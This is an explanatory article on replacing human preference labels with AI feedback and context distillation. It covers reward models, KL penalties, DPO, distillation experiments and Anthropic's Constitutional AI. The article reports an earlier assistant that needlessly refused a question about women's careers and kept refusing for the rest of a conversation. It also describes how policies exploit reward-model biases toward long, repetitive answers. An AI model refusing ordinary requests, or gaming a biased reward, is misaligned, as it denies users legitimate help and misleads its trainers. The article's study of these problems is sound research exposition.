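# Replacing human preference labels with AI feedback and context distillation

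## Human comparison labels and two ways of doing without them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is first trained on a vast body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This makes it knowledgeable but a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then went on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the properties of the year 2009. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

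Much of that further training relies on comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and that recorded choice is a preference label. Researchers tried the idea on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, then on summaries. In 2022, OpenAI used it to train models to follow general instructions, and later that year it released ChatGPT, which was trained with nearly the same method.

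These labels are slow and expensive to collect, and two techniques reduce the need for them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model makes the comparisons instead of a person. In context distillation, a model learns to behave without a written prompt the way it behaves with one. The techniques change different steps of the standard procedure, so that procedure needs explaining first.

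### How a model learns from comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the pattern. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), produces the starting model for the later training steps.

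The tuned model then wrote several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them, four to nine at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that comparing answers is also much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch. Its running example is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, so it doesn't show whether the rater preferred the answer for its accuracy or its length.

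Tens of thousands of choices can't cover everything a model might write. The next step is therefore to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Developers usually build it from the tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The scores have to account for the labels, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

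P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If they are 1 and 0, then exp(1) is 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, so the chance that a rater prefers A is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. Scores of 5 and 4 also give 73%, because only the gap matters. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the collected labels as likely as possible. The loss for a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the formula's probability for the rater's choice. With scores of 1 and 0, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

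Reward models fit human preference labels only loosely, and they can hardly avoid this because labellers disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. Their reward models were about as accurate, predicting the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of unfamiliar labellers 69.6% of the time.

The last step uses no new labels. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to give answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this step. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

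Without a brake, the policy would drift. The reward model has learned mostly from answers by the starting model, and far away from those its scores are guesswork. Lambert lists the symptoms of a run that has gone off the rails, among them repeated text and sudden switches of language. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

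KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

In words: draw answers y from the distribution P, take the logarithm of how much likelier each one is under P than under Q, and average. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as P puts weight on answers that Q makes rare. It isn't a true distance, since swapping P and Q changes the result. With P as the policy and Q as a frozen copy of the starting model, training maximises

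average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where the number β sets the price of drifting.

The best policy under this objective is the starting model's probability of each answer multiplied by exp(reward / β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) take this formula from earlier work. Suppose the starting model writes each answer in the earlier pair, with scores 1 and 0, half the time. With β at 1, the trained policy writes A 73% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.11. With β at 0.25, it writes A 98% of the time, at a divergence of 0.60.

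Rafailov and colleagues use this result to derive direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the frozen starting model. This combines two training stages into one but still uses the same labels.

### Why developers want fewer human labels

The obvious reason to replace human labels is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. An earlier Google study, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper.

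Human labels can also arrive slowly, which matters especially in the middle of a project. Lambert describes contracts that deliver labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and suppliers who schedule mathematics and coding work weeks in advance. Preference labels are most useful when they are on-policy, meaning that the labeled answers came from the current model or a closely related one. By the time a slow batch arrives, its answers may come from a model that is no longer being trained.

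Some of the text that labellers read is unpleasant. The InstructGPT labellers recorded whether an answer contained sexual or violent content, whether it denigrated a protected class, and whether it encouraged abuse, terrorism or self-harm. To train a model to handle harmful requests well, a developer needs examples of its bad responses, and under plain RLHF a person has to read them.

Human comparisons are also limited by the rater's ability to tell the answers apart. Even on everyday prompts, the InstructGPT labellers had to infer what the user meant, and their instructions told them to skip very unclear tasks. Faced with a long proof or a large change to a program, a rater without the right training can judge only by fluency and layout. It doesn't follow that a model judges any better. Lambert points to research in which the best mix sends the difficult cases to people and the bulk to a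 model, which is the opposite of what this argument would suggest. This is the weakest of the four arguments for replacing raters, unless separate evidence shows that the model can tell a good proof from a bad one.

### RLAIF and context distillation

RLAIF keeps the same procedure but replaces the human labeler with a judge, a language model that compares or scores answers. The judge is given the prompt and two candidate answers, A and B, and returns a choice, often as a probability such as 0.7 for A (a soft label). Liu and colleagues describe this as replacing the probability that a human prefers A to B with the probability that an AI does. The reward model and the policy then train as before. In a variant that Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the judge scores the policy's answers during training, so no reward model is needed. The name RLAIF comes from Constitutional AI, a 2022 method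 from Anthropic in which the judge works from written principles.

Context distillation, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2021, makes the effect of a prompt permanent by training a model to behave the same way without it. For example, a page of instructions before every question may make a model's answers more careful or more polite. A teacher, the model with the instructions in its prompt, answers a set of questions. A student, usually the same model without the instructions, is then trained to match the teacher's outputs, for example by lowering the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the teacher's. This requires no human-written demonstrations or human comparisons of answers. However, the student can learn only what the prompt already brings out in the teacher, so the method is of little use when no wording of the prompt produces the desired behaviour.

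| Step | RLHF | RLAIF | Context distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | People write them | Usually unchanged | The teacher writes them with the prompt in view |
| Preference labels | People compare answers | A judge compares answers | None |
| Reward model | Learns from human labels | Learns from the judge's labels, or drops out if the judge gives the reward | None |
| Final training | The policy maximises reward minus the KL penalty | The same | The student imitates the teacher |

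People stay involved in both methods. Somebody chooses the questions, and somebody writes the instructions that the judge or the teacher reads.

### Random and systematic errors

Whether a judge can stand in for a rater depends less on how many mistakes each makes than on what kind.

Take a pair for which 70 out of 100 careful raters prefer A. Now flip a fifth of the labels at random, as tired or hasty raters might. Of the 70 votes for A, 14 go over to B, and of the 30 votes for B, 6 go over to A. That leaves A with 62. In general, if a share e of the labels flips, a true preference of p becomes

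p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p)

With p at 0.7 and e at 0.2, the expected share of labels favouring A is 0.62. Errors move this share towards an even split, but they don't change which answer is preferred as long as e is below a half. They do increase the number of labels needed. A's lead over an even split reaches two standard errors after about 21 labels if the share is 70%, and after about 65 if it is 62%.

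A judge that makes no random mistakes may still add half a point to the score of the longer answer. If the shorter answer is better by 0.3, this judge puts the longer one ahead by 0.2, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a 57% preference for the shorter answer becomes 45%. The same reversal happens in every pair where the shorter answer is better by less than 0.5, and collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. When the shorter answer is better by a full point, it is still preferred, but 62% of the time instead of 73%, which on that pair alone looks the same as the effect of random noise.

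Agreement between labellers is limited evidence that their labels are correct. If every pair had one right answer, and each labeller missed it independently and equally often, the 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT labellers would imply an error rate of about 16%. But two labellers who both favour long answers will tend to make the same mistakes, and those mistakes count as agreement. Similarly, a judge can give the same verdict on a pair twice and be wrong both times.

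Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. A plausible reason is that the differing quirks of forty contractors partly cancel out, while a single model judge applies the same quirks to every pair. The rule is probably right about which labels are noisier and which are more biased, but it is not a measured result, and Lambert's book also lists systematic faults in human labels, including a preference for long answers and for answers that flatter the user.

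Policy training then magnifies any systematic bias. Liu and colleagues argue that accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to this problem because the policy moves towards the answers that the reward model overrates. Wordy and repetitive text is a common result. The formula for the best policy shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, the longer one gets its half-point bonus, and β is 0.1. The trained policy then favours the longer answer by exp(5), or about 148 to 1. With enough labels, random flips create no such bonus because they don't favour length or any other feature.

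## Context distillation: training a prompt into the model

The first context distillation experiment, reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), used a prompt of about 4,600 words. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations between a person and an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two Anthropic researchers had written it without much planning, before the team had any tests to tune it against. When the team put the prompt in front of a new conversation, their language model continued in the assistant's manner.

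The prompt worked, but it left only about 1,500 of the 8,192 tokens the model could read at once, and the model had to process the prompt again for every conversation. The obvious fix is to fine-tune the model on the text of the 14 conversations.

Askell and colleagues use a list of numbers to show why fine-tuning a model on the prompt teaches the wrong thing. If the prompt contains the numbers 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. If the model is fine-tuned on the same list, it learns that texts tend to begin 1, 2, 3. It doesn't start with 64 when it has no prompt, although it continues the count if given the beginning. In the same way, a model fine-tuned on 14 polite conversations learns to reproduce them, but the developer wanted it to produce a new one.

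Context distillation trains on the effect of the prompt instead of its text. Training minimises

KL(p0(X|C) ‖ pθ(X))

where p0 is the original model, C is the prompt, X is a piece of text from a large corpus, and pθ is the student. In the counting example, the teacher with the list in view puts nearly all its probability on 64, so the student learns to open with 64 too.

The team ran its largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, on ordinary text preceded by the prompt, and stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens at each position. Half of the text came from the pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The team then trained models of every size to predict the stored probabilities without the prompt.

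The researchers tested the distilled model with about 200 questions on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked which answer it favoured. It did about as well as the prompted model and better than a model fine-tuned on the prompt's text, though its lead over the fine-tuned model shrank considerably when they gave that model two example conversations. Harmlessness scores also rose, although none of the 14 conversations in the prompt shows the assistant refusing a harmful request.

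To measure toxicity, Askell and colleagues gave the models 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and scored the continuations with an automatic detector. Without prompting or distillation, larger models wrote more toxic text. Prompting and distillation both lowered the scores, by similar amounts in the larger models. However, the prompted and distilled models were asked to complete each opening with something non-toxic, while the untreated models received only the opening. That request may account for some of the drop, but it can't explain why distillation matched prompting, since both groups received it.

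Contractors who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time. The team treats this as weak evidence that distillation loses something. Even a small gap could matter here because these raters weren't very discerning. They preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to one a quarter of its size only 55% of the time.

### Separate templates for teacher and student

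Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) turned the technique into a general method in *Learning by Distilling Context*. The developer needs unlabelled inputs, which the model can generate from a few examples. A teacher template adds full instructions to each input, and a student template adds little or nothing. An answer extractor then keeps only the part of the teacher's output that the student should learn, such as the final answer without the working. The student starts as a copy of the teacher and learns to produce the extracted answer from the shorter prompt, while the teacher stays frozen.

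In the main test, the teacher saw a task description with two good and two bad examples, and the student saw only the input. Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 100, measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. The student averaged 9.0 over ten tasks before training, because it could not tell which task to do. After training it averaged 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. Distillation therefore closed about three quarters of the gap, and the student needed 11 times fewer tokens at inference.

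The extractor matters most when the teacher has to reason. A small model that wrote out its working correctly answered 93% of additions of up to eight digits. The student, trained only on that model's final answers, went from 0% to 95% without writing out any working. Snell and colleagues also trained a model on the same worked sums and then on direct answers, and it reached 72%.

Distillation can also make better use of a few human-made examples than ordinary fine-tuning does. In one task, models turned English questions into database queries, with eight solved examples available per database. A model with all eight in its prompt got 28.2% of new queries right, and the student distilled from it got 27.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same eight examples gave 18.9%.

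Context distillation doesn't work if the prompt doesn't improve the teacher's performance. When Snell and colleagues distilled explanations of why answers were right or wrong, the student's gain on a task correlated at 0.75 with the teacher's gain from reading the explanations, and on some tasks neither model improved.

### Training on the student's own answers

Both methods train the student on text it didn't write, but at inference it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. If the teacher rarely makes a mistake in the third line of a calculation, the student gets little training in what to do after one.

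Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write the text instead. One training step at Microsoft Research went like this:

1. The student receives a question, without the prompt, and writes a complete answer.
2. The teacher, by default a frozen model, reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer.
3. At each position in the answer, the training program compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, using the 256 tokens that the student rates likeliest.
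4. An update to the student's weights reduces the average difference. Tokens that the teacher rates higher than the student become more likely, and tokens that it rates lower become less likely.

The Microsoft team also swapped the two sides of the KL divergence. Askell and colleagues minimised KL(teacher ‖ student), the forward direction, which averages over what the teacher would write. Ye and colleagues minimise KL(student ‖ teacher), the reverse direction, which averages over what the student would write. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat:

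forward: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

reverse: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

The positive part of the forward divergence comes from the token that the student uses too rarely, while that of the reverse divergence comes from the token it uses too often. Both divergences fall to zero when the student matches the teacher's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the direction would hardly matter if students could copy their teachers perfectly.

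The direction of the divergence matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose a teacher opens its answers with A or B 49.5% of the time each, and with a bad opening, C, 1% of the time. The student can learn only two patterns, either using each opening a third of the time or using A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each. The forward divergence is 0.36 for the even pattern and 1.59 for the concentrated one, so forward training picks the student that writes the bad opening a third of the time. The reverse divergences are 0.91 and 0.63, so reverse training picks the student that nearly always writes A. That student makes fewer mistakes, but it rarely writes B, which is just as good as A. Ye and colleagues blame the forward direction for hallucinations because it can lead a student to give too much probability to bad outputs like C.

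Their experiments change the direction and the source of the text together, so they can't show which change helps. Two other papers separate the two changes. Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, kept the forward direction and varied only which model wrote the text. On one logic task, with a larger model as teacher and no special prompt, the student's probability of solving a problem in all four attempts was 53.2% after training on its own text and 40.8% after training on the teacher's. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) reports that the reverse direction gave higher average accuracy whichever model wrote the text. Each change seems to help on its own.

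### Students that outscore the prompted model

Ye and colleagues distilled two kinds of prompt. The first were system prompts that an earlier project had optimised for medical exam questions or for spotting harmful posts. The second were notes that a model wrote for itself after attempting 30 problems without seeing the correct answers. These notes covered mathematics and two games: Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without stepping into a hole, and Sokoban, where the player pushes a box onto a target. A typical mathematics note was to look for repeating patterns in remainders.

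The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly or games won. "Older distillation" means the forward direction on the teacher's text. In each row, teacher and student are the same size.

| Prompt | Model | No prompt | With prompt | Older distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random notes | Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Maths, best notes | Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
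| Frozen Lake, random notes | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Frozen Lake, best notes | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, best notes | Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
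| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

On-policy training beats the older method in every row but one. More surprisingly, the student, with no prompt, beats the prompted model in all eleven rows. Snell and colleagues had described the teacher's score as a general upper bound on the student's.

Ye and colleagues point out that the student trains on questions the prompted model never saw. In the same group's follow-up, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) add that the teacher acts like a reward model, scoring every token the student generates. Reverse KL may also contribute. If a teacher gives the right answer 60% of the time and spreads the rest over several wrong ones, a student that concentrates on the most likely answer will score above 60%.

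The student's lead over the prompted model could also come from how the student was selected. In the mathematics and game runs, the team saved the student every two steps over 50 steps of training and kept the version with the highest test accuracy. The prompted model was not picked from 25 versions in this way. On 128 games, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of more than four percentage points, so picking the best of many versions could produce a lead as large as the one in the table. This affects the comparison between the two kinds of distillation less if the team selected both students the same way.

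In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built on the Microsoft code and data, wrote new optimised prompts for each model, and averaged the last three saved versions instead of picking the best. Across eight combinations of model and task with medical and safety prompts, the distilled student beat the prompted model once, though it usually came within two or three points. These results fit the older view that distillation recovers most of a prompt's effect, but can't be relied on to beat the prompt, at least for system prompts.

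Some of the Microsoft findings don't depend on that lead. Students trained on their own text forgot less. After training on Frozen Lake, their accuracy on an unrelated instruction-following test was 67.1%, compared with 67.3% before training and 65.1% with the older method. A frozen teacher was also a much safer choice than one that changes along with the student. On Sokoban, the student scored 53.9% with a frozen teacher and 18.8% with a changing one.

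Dong and colleagues ran the process in rounds. In each round, the model played, wrote notes on what happened, and learned the notes by distillation. Win rates rose from round to round without human labels or a reward model, and by the third round the answers in one experiment were about 30% shorter. But after each move, the game showed whether the move was legal and whether the player had fallen into a hole. A conversation with a user has no fixed rules that could provide this kind of feedback.

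### When the prompt comes back

Leaving a safety prompt in place after distilling it, as a developer might reasonably do for extra assurance, lowered accuracy in 8 of the 14 settings Wang and colleagues tested.

The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions. Before training, the prompt raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. After training, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it. Of the questions it got right without the prompt, it got 15.7% wrong when the prompt was added back. The model answered without random sampling, so the prompt caused these changes. In one version of Frozen Lake, the figure was 41.2%, but the team sampled one random game per condition, and a model can lose a game it won before by chance alone.

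The cause is probably the training objective, which compares the teacher's outputs only with those the student produces without the prompt. It doesn't constrain the student's outputs when the prompt is present. Wang and colleagues added a term that penalises the student when its output with the prompt differs from its output without it. Averaged over all settings, the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned fell by 7.2 percentage points, and in the Llama example it fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. But in one Frozen Lake setting where the prompt was still useful after training, the added term lowered the win rate with the prompt from 86.5% to 70.1%. All of these results come from single training runs.

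### Giving the teacher instructions or answers

The prompt can also contain the correct answer to each question, which makes the prompted model a strong teacher. But somebody has to produce the answers, which brings back much of the labelling that distillation was supposed to avoid. Experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that short instructions can work better.

Their task was to translate English statements into formal logic so that a program could work out whether a conclusion follows. The student, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, typically made mistakes that were easy to classify, such as leaving out the symbol for "every" when translating a general rule. The team wrote a one-sentence instruction against each of five mistakes and compared using these instructions with showing the teacher the correct translation.

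Before training, the student had a 28.9% chance of solving a ProofWriter problem four times out of four. Training it on a larger teacher with nothing extra in its prompt raised that to 53.2%. Adding correct translations to the teacher's prompt raised it to 58.2%, and adding the sentence about "every" instead raised it to 70.3%. The gap between these two methods was wider on another dataset, ProverQA. Compared with students whose teacher had seen nothing extra, those whose teacher had seen correct translations of ProofWriter problems scored 14.2 points lower, and those whose teacher had seen the sentence about "every" scored 1.5 points higher. In seven of eight experiments, students did better on unfamiliar datasets when their teacher had been given instructions rather than answers.

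With five instructions to try, one is likely to look good by chance. The test on a second family of models is more convincing because it reused the two instructions that had already won. On ProverQA, the winning instruction raised the score by 4.7 points, while the answers raised it by 0.7. When the researchers tested the same students on ProofWriter, the instruction raised the score by 7.9 points and the answers lowered it by 8.7.

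Giving the small model the instructions directly, without training, barely helped and often made its performance worse. The larger teacher model could follow the instructions, and the small model learned from the teacher's outputs. Experts still had to examine the mistakes and know what a correct translation looks like, but they wrote a few rules instead of labelling each problem.

Putting answers in the teacher's prompt especially harms models that reason at length before replying. A teacher that has been given the answer rarely needs to reconsider, so it assigns low probability to the words with which the student stops and reconsiders. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), from a Princeton group, found that such training weakens self-correction and makes strong reasoning models worse, and that the harm grows with the amount of information only the teacher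 has. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) retested two methods in which the teacher is a copy of the model that is also given the answers or other feedback. The gains reported for these methods often failed to carry over to new problems, and came largely from overfitting or from reasoning habits that the model already had.

The instructions in a prompt can also be wrong. In *MDSKILL* (2026), the prompt held notes on skills that an AI agent had collected from earlier tasks. Distilling the notes worked better than ignoring them, but the student also learned from the unreliable ones. The best results came from reversing the distillation, using the model's behaviour without the notes to correct its behaviour with them.

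### What has to be in the prompted model already

Context distillation requires no human input beyond a prompt and unlabelled questions. Meta and OpenAI later used the technique to train safety rules into their models. But every new prompt needs its own training run, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes as too slow for interactive use.

The algebra shows why the method can't supply a judgement that the prompted model doesn't already make. Minimising KL(student ‖ prompted teacher) is the same as maximising

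average of log(P(y with prompt) / P(y without prompt)) − KL(student ‖ starting model)

where both probabilities in the first term come from the starting model. This is the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback with β at 1, except that the reward is now the change that the prompt makes. An answer that the prompt makes four times as likely earns a reward of log 4, or 1.39. If the prompt leaves a good answer and a subtly wrong one equally likely relative to before, both earn zero, and the student learns nothing about which is better. Repeating the training on more questions doesn't change that. (The student may still pick up traits of the teacher that nobody wrote into the prompt.)

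Human comparisons can add such judgements. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) began with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, which distillation had made good enough to be worth rating. At first, it was the only model they had for raters to talk to, and it produced the answers for their first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. Reward models trained on human labels then chose the better answer in 86% of Anthropic's 200-odd test questions, well ahead of the distilled language models. Part of that lead may come from the format, because reward models are trained specifically to compare answers, but the labels evidently contained something that the 14 conversations hadn't brought out.

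Anthropic soon stopped using context distillation before RLHF. *Constitutional AI* (2022) says its RLHF models started directly from pretrained models because the improvement from reinforcement learning "was much more significant" than the improvement from distillation. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, and Anthropic had improved its pretrained models in the meantime, so it isn't a controlled test. The claim is still plausible, because a small early improvement would make little difference if later training moves the model much further in the same direction.

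Starting from a distilled model can even hinder reinforcement learning. In one experiment in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, a model distilled with reverse KL fell from about 45% to about 36% on a mathematics test during reinforcement learning, while a model distilled with forward KL rose from about 40% to about 45%. Reinforcement learning needs some variety in the model's answers to find better ones, and reverse KL had removed more of that variety than forward KL had.

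Distillation can also train the judge instead of the policy. *RM-OPD* (2026) gives written evaluation criteria to a teacher that assesses answers, and trains a student judge to apply the criteria without being given them. The teacher must still be able to apply the criteria correctly.

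## Constitutional AI and its sixteen written principles

In Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in December 2022, a model rewrites its own answers to meet written criteria, and a judge then uses those criteria to compare pairs of answers.

Anthropic wanted to fix its assistant's tendency to dodge many sensitive questions. It had trained the assistant earlier in 2022 with RLHF, using human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. When a user asked about the best career path for a woman, the assistant apologised and declined to respond. After one objectionable question, it could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. Raters had rewarded such replies because they were harmless.

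The experiments in *Constitutional AI* begin with a different model, trained only on human comparisons of which response was more helpful. This helpful-only model tended to comply with harmful requests. The goal was to make it harmless without using human labels about harm.

### Critique and revision

Crowdworkers had already written thousands of prompts meant to bait a model into harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful-only model recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The training program then adds an instruction to identify ways in which the model's last response was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The program adds a second instruction to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the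 model's new answer advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.

The program keeps the user's question and the rewritten answer, and drops everything in between. A model trained on these pairs learns to give the better answer straight away. This is close to context distillation, because the training example leaves out the instructions that produced the answer.

Each principle consists of a request for a critique and a request for a revision. The team wrote 16 principles for this stage, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each of four rounds of revision. Some covered narrow topics, such as gender bias or suitability for young children.

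Drawing principles at random sometimes produced odd results. In another example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks, and the second critique describes that answer as perfect. The fourth critique, probably in response to the principle about children, says that discussing illegality may be too intense for them. The model then removes the legal warning, although nothing suggests that the user was a child.

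The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Small models did better when they wrote a critique before revising, while large models did about as well without one. The team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Reward models trained on human labels gave each further revision a higher score for harmlessness and a lower one for helpfulness. Using more principles made no clear difference to the harmlessness scores.

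The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests. In later tests with crowdworkers, the resulting model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained on human harm labels. It was also less helpful than either.

This stage mainly prepares the model for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen answers that the model already writes sometimes. A helpful-only model rarely refuses a harmful request and explains why, so without this stage there would be few such answers to reinforce.

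### Turning a judge's probabilities into labels

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each attack prompt. The judge, a pretrained language model, reads the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one principle drawn at random from a separate list of 16. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The prompt ends with "The answer is:", so the judge's next words are its choice. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.42 and B a probability of 0.18, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a soft label of 0.7 for A.

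Before relying on AI-generated labels, the team tested whether language models could pick the better answer in 438 pairs. The models were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that language models with more than 52 billion parameters would match those reward models. The larger models were more accurate when they reasoned in writing before choosing. But Anthropic's researchers wrote the test and decided which answers were better, so a high score shows agreement with those researchers rather than with people in general.

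Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, which record only the judge's preferred answer. The training loss shows what changes. For a soft label t in favour of A, the loss is

−t × ln(P) − (1 − t) × ln(1 − P)

where P is the reward model's own probability that A is better. The loss is smallest when P equals t. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that puts the two scores ln(t / (1 − t)) apart. A label of 0.7 calls for a gap of 0.85. A hard label sets t to 1, and then no gap is large enough, because widening it always lowers the loss a little more.

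Human labels are hard too, but raters disagree, so their votes over many similar pairs still show which cases are close. Recording only a judge's top choice removes that information. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.7 in each of these pairs, its top choice is always A, and a mild preference looks like certainty. The team suspects that soft labels helped because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated at about 70% were better about 70% of the time.

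The team also tried having the judge write out its reasoning before choosing, and used the helpful-only model as the judge because its written reasoning was better. Writing out the reasoning made the probabilities less well calibrated. The judge has usually picked an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the probability that follows is close to 0 or 1 even when the two answers are almost equally good. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses.

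The remedy was to clamp the labels, moving any probability outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, and 40% and 60% helped more. With the tighter limits, a label of 99% becomes 60%, and the gap between scores that best fits it shrinks from 4.6 to 0.41. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, and the penalty for drifting from that model has a weight, β, of 0.1. The best policy would then favour the preferred answer by about 58 to 1 with the clamped label and about 10^20 to 1 without clamping. A real reward model learns from many pairs and won't fit each label exactly, but the example shows how overconfident labels could push a policy to extremes.

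Clamping also discards information. Since nearly all the original probabilities were close to 0 or 1, nearly all the clamped labels must have been 0.4 or 0.6. A pair with one dangerous answer and one safe one can get the same label as a pair of almost identical refusals. Averaging the judge's probabilities over several separate chains of thought would preserve more of the difference between such pairs, but would take several times as much compute per label.

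### The human work that remained

The reward model learned from comparisons of responses. A model labeled the comparisons about harm, and people labeled the rest, about 43% of the total.

| Material | Amount | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | Crowdworkers |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | 182,831 | The judge |
| Attack prompts | 42,496 | Crowdworkers |
| Further attack prompts | 140,335 | A pretrained model, imitating examples |
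| Principles | 16 for revision, 16 for comparison | Anthropic's researchers |
| Worked examples of critiques, revisions and comparisons | A small set | Anthropic's researchers |

The worked examples, known as few-shot examples, came before the real task in the prompt. Without them, the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision.

Human judgement also entered indirectly, through the helpful-only model, which was trained on human helpfulness labels. This model wrote and revised the first-stage answers and judged the comparisons that used written reasoning. The researchers expected extensive prompting could replace those labels too, but left that for later work. So the experiment tests AI labels only on harm. Harm may be easier to judge than helpfulness, because a reader can often recognise a dangerous answer without knowing whether it is correct.

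### What the crowdworkers preferred

To test the finished models, crowdworkers chatted with two at a time and chose the better answer to each message. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 saved versions of the models. The team converted these choices into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a model rated 100 points higher is preferred about 64% of the time.

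The models trained on AI harm labels were rated significantly more harmless than those trained with RLHF, with little loss of helpfulness. Written reasoning made a small difference. The version trained on clamped labels seemed slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful than the version trained on soft labels.

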